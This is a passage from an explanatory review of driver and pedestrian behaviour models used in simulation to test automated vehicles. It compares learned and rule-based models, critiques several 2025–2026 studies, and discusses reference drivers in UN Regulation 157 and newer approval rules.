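| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simple network | 63.13% | 75.36% | 0.03 |
| Network that outputs a spread of actions | 49.35% | 41.17% | 0.10 |
| Network that weighs surrounding cars over time | 44.60% | 4.99% | 0.15 |
| Random acceleration and steering | 90.75% | 52.24% | 0.05 |

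The last column compares the distributions of speed, acceleration, headway and speed relative to the car ahead with those of human drivers, where 0 is a perfect match. The simple network matched human drivers best but crashed more than any other fitted model. Even random driving matched them better than the IDM did. These results are possible because a model can produce a realistic range of speeds and accelerations but at the wrong moments.

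The crash rates are strong evidence against relying on simple imitation, but not against learned models in general. They come from small networks trained on one set of motorway recordings. These networks controlled sideways acceleration directly, while the rule-based models only chose between lanes. In Liang's 60-second simulations, the learned model SMART collided about as rarely as the rule-based simulator SUMO.

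Jiang and colleagues then trained automated vehicles in traffic controlled by each model. Vehicles trained among the crash-prone networks generally coped well with rule-based traffic, but those trained among rule-based drivers often did badly among the networks. Training in random traffic also worked poorly. Unrealistic drivers can therefore be useful for training if their behaviour has some structure, which is another reason not to treat a model's usefulness for training as proof that it is realistic.

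### An agent for urban junctions

*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that includes more of the driver's situation. The agent calculates which vehicles block the driver's view and ignores any car hidden behind them. Several smaller networks learn different ways of interacting, and reinforcement learning then corrects the resulting path.

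At a US junction from the INTERACTION dataset, the agent and a version of SMART had similar average position errors, 0.57 m and 0.59 m. But on five measures of interaction, such as the time to collision when a driver finishes adjusting speed, the agent's distributions were 39.9% to 87.1% closer than SMART's to those of human drivers. The agent still beat SMART on all five measures when trained only on data from a different junction.

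The comparison favours the new agent because the same five measures served as rewards during its training, and because the researchers ran SMART with placeholders instead of real map data. The reward is also questionable because it is higher for values that were common in the training data. If 70% of drivers adjusted their speed briefly and 30% took longer, an agent that always adjusted briefly would receive the highest reward. Limits on how far the correction can move the car may have kept the reward from removing too much variety from the agent's driving.

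The visibility calculation is the most convincing psychological part because its meaning doesn't depend on fitting. In scenes with a blocked view, including it roughly halved the mismatch in how long drivers spent adjusting their speed. It only describes what a driver could see, not where they looked. The "styles" have weaker support. Hu and colleagues describe one as relatively aggressive because it took a wider, faster turn in an example. They haven't tested the agent with an automated vehicle that it has to respond to, and leave this for future work.

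### The case for learned drivers and hybrids

The best argument for learned drivers is the range of scenes they cover. The Commotions model and the original Delft merging model each handle only two road users on fixed paths. A learned traffic model can control dozens of cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a road layout that nobody wrote rules for. A developer who needs to simulate a whole town has little choice but to use either learned drivers or drivers that follow much simpler rules.

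Machine-learned drivers are not yet reliable over long periods. Rahmani and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep simulations stable for more than ten seconds, particularly in dense urban traffic, because one road user's mistake changes the situation for everyone else.

Hybrids could keep this range while adding human limits that researchers can check. Wang, Dogar and Markkula's simulated drivers and pedestrians followed recorded paths more closely when they had realistic limits on eyesight and movement. Researchers could add a similar limit to a learned traffic model by hiding the merging car from it while the simulated driver looks away. The variable would have a clear meaning, whether the driver is looking away, and researchers could compare the resulting braking delay with that of real drivers whose gaze they had recorded.

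Recorded traffic includes distracted drivers, so a network trained on it reproduces some of their late braking even when none of its input is hidden. Hiding input to simulate glances away from the road would therefore count distraction twice. To avoid this, researchers would need to train the network on recordings that show where each driver was looking, and give it only what that driver could see.

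## Using driver models to test and approve automated vehicles

A model that correctly predicts how motorway drivers treat one another may still be wrong about how they treat an automated vehicle. The vehicle may move in ways that human drivers rarely do, such as stopping on the slip road to wait for a very long gap. Drivers may also recognise it as automated and treat it differently, even when it moves just like a human-driven car.

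### Counterfactual validity

The vehicle under test was usually not on the road when researchers recorded the data, so safety tests depend heavily on counterfactual validity, which is a model's ability to respond correctly to behaviour missing from that data.

Recording more of the same traffic doesn't solve the problem. In this invented example, half of motorway drivers are willing to let a merging car in, and they show it by flashing their headlights, which the recordings don't capture. Merging drivers edge towards the lane in 80% of encounters with willing drivers and 10% of encounters with unwilling ones. Among the recorded encounters in which a car edged over, the share of willing drivers is

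$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.89$$

A model trained on these recordings would learn that motorway drivers make room 89% of the time when a car edges over. But if an automated vehicle cannot interpret the headlights and edges over in every encounter, only 50% of drivers will make room, assuming that edging over does not influence their decision.

The model would still pass a test on held-out recordings, because the merging drivers in those recordings also chose when to edge over. To find the 50% figure, researchers would need an experiment in which a car edges over at random, regardless of what the other driver has signalled.

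*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) points out that developers often test their planning software without any people. Using driver models instead of replayed recordings lets the surrounding cars react, but the results are only as reliable as the models. The planning software usually contains a driver model too, so both could share the same mistake. In the example, a planner that expects 89% of drivers to make room would do well among simulated drivers who make room 89% of the time.

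Scarì and colleagues instead had people in a driving simulator merge with a car driven by one of the most popular controllers, and used merges between two human drivers as a baseline. They measured the drivers' workload, how safe they felt, what they thought of the other car's driving, and whether the merge succeeded. They found important differences in drivers' experience that a count of collisions would miss.

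### Fifty drivers and three kinds of automated car

The virtual-reality experiment with 50 New York drivers is closer to what a test of counterfactual validity requires, because the researchers controlled how the other car behaved. Drivers met an automated car at a four-way junction with yield signs. One type of automated car always gave way, another never did, and a third decided when to cross using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Right of way sometimes belonged to the driver and sometimes to the automated car, and in one layout it was ambiguous.

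*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* lists the number of trials in which each vehicle went first. Those counts give the following percentages.

| Automated car | Driver went first when the driver had right of way | Driver went first when the automated car had right of way | Driver went first when right of way was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 81% | 72% | 73% |
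| Imitates human drivers | 69% | 45% | 60% |
| Never gives way | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Drivers nearly always let the car that never gave way go first, even when they had right of way. This is unsurprising, since insisting would have meant a crash. When the car did yield (top row), it still went first in about a quarter of trials, apparently because the driver waited too. A simulated driver who always accepts an offer to go first would not reproduce these hesitations.

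The 2026 paper then fits a response map, an equation for how hard the driver accelerates or brakes:

$$u_h(t)=w_h^{\top}x_h+w_{av}^{\top}x_{av}+b$$

Here $x_h$ and $x_{av}$ are the positions of the driver's car and the automated car over a 3 s window, which ends half a second before the driver's response to allow for reaction time. The weights $w_h$ and $w_{av}$ and the constant $b$ come from the data. The output $u_h$ runs from −1 for the hardest braking to 1 for the hardest acceleration. Unlike most game-theoretic models, the map doesn't assume that the driver's response is the best one available.

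The maps differ between the three cars. In one layout where the automated car went first, drivers braked when the yielding or human-like car was close. With the car that never gave way, the map shows the driver accelerating, which the paper interprets as the driver expecting the car to be out of the way soon.

The evidence that the maps predict well is weak. The paper tested each map on trials left out of the fitting and reports a mean squared error below 1 for all 31 maps, against a possible maximum of 4. But always predicting zero (neither braking nor accelerating) would give an error of no more than 1, because drivers' inputs range from −1 to 1. If those inputs were typically about 0.3 in size, the error would be only about 0.09. The two worst maps scored 0.63 and 0.59. It would be more useful to report how much each map improves on always predicting zero or the driver's average input.

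The paper also fitted separate maps for trials in which the driver went first and trials in which the automated car did. That order isn't yet known when an automated vehicle is approaching a junction, so it wouldn't be clear which map to use. The experiment shows that the other car's driving style changes how people respond, but not whether people treat an automated car differently from a human-driven one that moves in the same way.

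### Trust, caution and learning

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in an automated vehicle. That figure is weak evidence of how people drive near these vehicles. Someone who would never ride in one might leave it extra room, or might cut in front of it because they are sure it will brake.

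Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing that a car is automated by keeping its movement the same and changing what people believe about it. Scarì and colleagues describe studies in which researchers hide a human driver inside an apparently automated car, and simulator studies in which they tell participants that a person is driving a pre-programmed car. These methods can show how people respond to the label, but the car in the first kind of study isn't automated, and the car in the second usually follows a fixed program.

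Drivers may also learn to exploit a cautious vehicle. In the earlier payoff table, a motorway driver who holds speed loses 20 if the merging car goes, while one who makes room always loses 2. Holding speed is therefore better when the chance that the merging car goes is below 10%. Suppose a driver starts with an estimate of 15%, as if from seeing automated cars go in 3 of 20 encounters. The driver makes room at first, but if the next 11 automated cars all wait, the estimate falls to 3 in 31, just under 10%, and the driver stops making room.

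The same vehicle could then do well in tests with new participants but get stuck on slip roads a year later. A driver model with fixed beliefs would not predict the change. The opposite could also happen if people learn that the vehicles are predictable and become more willing to cooperate.

The experiments described here are too short to show which is more likely. The 50 drivers in virtual reality had about 12 encounters each. In one of the most thorough tests of an interactive controller, 24 participants met it three times each, according to Scarì and colleagues. Drivers in some cities may now meet automated taxis every day. The response-map paper cites 400,000 Waymo trips a week in early 2026. Researchers could measure adaptation by testing the same people repeatedly over several months, or by comparing drivers in cities with and without these taxis.

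### Replacing a scripted pedestrian

The choice of simulated road user can change whether a vehicle passes a test. Wang, Dogar and colleagues showed this at a zebra crossing in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator (*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, 2026). An automated car approached at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian appeared beside the road when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away.

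CARLA's built-in pedestrian model covers walking towards a destination and simple avoidance movements, but not the decision whether to cross. The researchers compared it with the Commotions model, in which pedestrians weigh up the car's approach using imperfect vision. They tested both models with two automated drivers: CARLA's rule-based controller and Autoware, a complete open-source driving system. They did 20 runs of each combination at each of the four times.

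The cars never hit a Commotions pedestrian, but they hit CARLA's pedestrian several times, mostly when it appeared 10 or 14 s ahead of the car. Commotions pedestrians crossed first in about 10% of runs with a 6 s gap and nearly all runs with an 18 s gap. People also accept longer gaps more often, whereas CARLA's pedestrian showed no clear trend with gap length.

The pedestrian model also affected braking. When the car was 6 s away, CARLA's controller braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80% of runs with CARLA's scripted pedestrian. With Commotions pedestrians, it did so in fewer than 20% of runs at every time gap tested. A developer using the scripted pedestrian would conclude that the controller brakes harshly and hits people, but one using Commotions pedestrians might find little wrong with it.

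The more favourable verdict isn't necessarily correct. There were 160 runs with Commotions pedestrians, and even zero collisions in 160 independent runs would be compatible with a collision rate of almost 2%. These runs weren't independent, because they used only five simulated people at each time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulation misses failures that would occur in reality, from false alarms, when it produces failures that wouldn't. The scripted pedestrian probably caused false alarms, but only tests with real people could show whether the human-like one caused false confidence.

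### Tuning a car to its simulated pedestrians

Wang and colleagues then looked for dangerous encounters with plausible pedestrians. They measured danger by post-encroachment time, which is the time between the first and second road user passing the point where their paths cross. For each of 100 Commotions pedestrians, they searched for the starting time that gave the shortest post-encroachment time. It fell below their safety limit of 1.5 s for eight pedestrians, though those eight were not in danger on every run.

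The researchers next tuned one setting of CARLA's controller, the distance at which it makes an emergency stop. They tuned it separately on three sets of encounters: the eight dangerous ones, eight random Commotions encounters, and eight with a rule-based "jaywalker" that may dash out, freeze or retreat. They then tested every version on the 100 Commotions encounters from the search.

| Setting used | Average margin | Smallest margin | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car |
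|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous Commotions encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random Commotions encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the car on the dangerous encounters kept every margin above 1.5 s with less hard braking than tuning it on jaywalkers. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning on exaggerated pedestrian behaviour makes a car overcautious. The braking result supports this, though the extra delay was only 0.2 s.

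The comparison is biased towards the car tuned on dangerous Commotions encounters, because the final test included the eight encounters used to tune it and all the test pedestrians came from the Commotions model. If real pedestrians sometimes dash out, the car tuned on jaywalkers might be safer around them. The study therefore shows that the pedestrian model affects how an engineer would set up the car, but it does not show which setting is best on a real street.

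Another model built for CARLA covers more of what pedestrians do. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang and colleagues list ten behaviours from earlier research, including growing impatient, turning back and crossing lane by lane. By their count, CARLA's pedestrian shows three of the ten and theirs shows all of them. Their pedestrian reconsiders its action every 0.3 s and takes about 0.35 s to start changing its movement. But a simulated pedestrian could show all ten behaviours and still be hit far too often or too rarely, so showing them doesn't establish that the level of danger is realistic.

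### Estimating a crash rate from simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers assess automated vehicles in two ways. The first resembles a driving test, with set tasks such as responding to a car that cuts in. The second estimates how often the vehicle would crash in simulated everyday traffic.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulated traffic would take too long to produce enough of them. The testers therefore make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real drivers cuts in dangerously, and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10. Each crash that follows a dangerous cut-in counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If the automated vehicle crashes in 2% of these cut-ins, the estimate is two such crashes per million encounters.

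Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, which is true only if the model of everyday traffic is correct. If 5 in 10,000 drivers cut in dangerously, the true rate is ten crashes per million encounters. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct an error in the traffic model. That error could also depend on the vehicle under test, because drivers who have learned that automated cars always brake might cut in front of them more often.

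Research on the gap between simulation and reality has so far provided limited evidence about which differences from reality change a test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 measured more than one kind of outcome, such as both sensor accuracy and vehicle safety. Even those 61 do not necessarily identify the differences that change the verdict.

*Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* reports that one driver model behaved consistently in three simulators. That is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because a model with an unrealistic reaction time could behave just as consistently.

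### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It uses driver models as a benchmark for behaviour in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle. Any crash that the modelled driver avoids in simulation counts as preventable.

In their survey of driver models, Wang and colleagues explain that a reference driver should be careful, meaning it notices a risk in time, and competent, meaning it is skilled at avoiding that risk. The regulation includes two models of such a driver, and both can only brake.

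The Japanese model, based partly on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers, uses a fixed delay. When another car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s, and deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 s.

Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 8 m/s slower than the reference driver. The gap shrinks by 9.2 m during the driver's 1.15 s delay and by another 6.5 m while the driver brakes to the other car's speed. If the gap was 18 m when the delay began, the driver avoids a crash, so an automated vehicle should as well. If it was 14 m, the driver crashes, and the regulation's guidance treats the crash as unpreventable.

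The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² while a danger is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Neither reference driver model represents tiredness, distraction or anger, which is reasonable for a standard of good driving. But research on looming and evidence accumulation shows that a good driver's response depends on how quickly a danger grows. The Japanese model leaves this out because its delay is fixed. A car 1.8 m wide that drifts from the middle of a 3.5 m lane at 0.5 m/s is about 0.1 m over the lane marking when the model can first brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m over.

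### How the reference drivers performed in real near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both models with people in 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. They left out events in which distraction contributed or the volunteer steered away.

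They reconstructed each near-crash from video and radar, removed the volunteer's braking and let the reference driver take over. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the person | 27 events | 10 events |
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 events | 28 events |
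| Did not brake | 4 events | None |
| Typical difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | None |

The Japanese model crashed in three situations where ordinary volunteers had avoided crashing. All three involved a car moving sideways relatively fast, as expected from the model's fixed delay. If the model's typical delay were half a second shorter, the reference driver in the earlier example would need a gap of about 12 m instead of 16 m. Crashes at gaps between 12 and 16 m would then count as preventable.

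The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, can be too cautious, according to Olleja and colleagues. In five events it braked more than 2 s before the human driver did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. With a reference driver this cautious, a crash could count as preventable even though no human would have prevented it.

The case against the Japanese model is stronger than the case against the Fuzzy Safety Model. Drivers who notice a cut-in early and ease off gently don't have near-crashes, so SHRP2's near-crashes probably overrepresent people who braked late. The Japanese model is meant to represent a careful driver, so reacting more slowly than these people is a bad sign. The Fuzzy Safety Model reacts faster than they did, but careful drivers may do the same. An earlier study of normal German motorway traffic, cited by Olleja and colleagues, gives better evidence that the Fuzzy Safety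 Model is too cautious, because the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

The sample is also small and covers only one of the regulation's three situations. Still, a standard for approving vehicles should have passed a test like this before regulators adopted it. Olleja and colleagues found no earlier test of either model on crashes or near-crashes. They suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways.

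Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is neither drunk nor drowsy and is already looking at the danger. Defining the standard by the driver's psychological state is clearer than asking for a "careful" driver. The standard is also demanding, because real drivers are sometimes looking elsewhere when a conflict begins.

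### What the rules require in late 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum went beyond lane keeping and adopted rules for vehicles that drive themselves entirely, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries in different UN agreements. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

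The human standard and the requirement for credible simulation are both fairly general. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. They must also combine virtual testing with track and real-road tests, and monitor the vehicles after launch.

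The new rules do not prescribe a single reference driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a UK proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the human standard. A later version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that manufacturers may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly or combine approaches, with no single approach presumed better. Leaving the choice open avoids writing another flawed model into regulation, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with reference drivers of very different ability. The question is still under discussion, and "competent and careful driver assessments" are on the GlobalAutoRegs agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

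The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, these rules define the safety target as accidents per hour of driving, which doesn't require a model of an individual driver. A developer who estimates that rate in simulation still needs realistic traffic, for the same reasons that apply to importance sampling. For driver-assistance systems, a separate United Nations regulation includes principles for assessing whether a chain of simulation tools is credible.

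In the United Kingdom, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to careful and competent human drivers. Like the UN wording, this describes a level of safety and doesn't specify a driver model.

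None of these standards appears to require manufacturers to model the psychological state of surrounding drivers, but a manufacturer could do so as part of its evidence that a simulation is credible. The EU project BERTHA, for example, has developed models of varied human driving for validating automated vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026).

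When regulators do discuss psychological state, they mostly mean that of the person inside the automated vehicle. In a September 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, several countries wanted the vehicle to check, before handing over the driving, that its user is looking at relevant parts of the scene and can operate the controls. The European Commission has proposed monitoring safety on the road with measures such as headway and time to collision, which are both kinematic.
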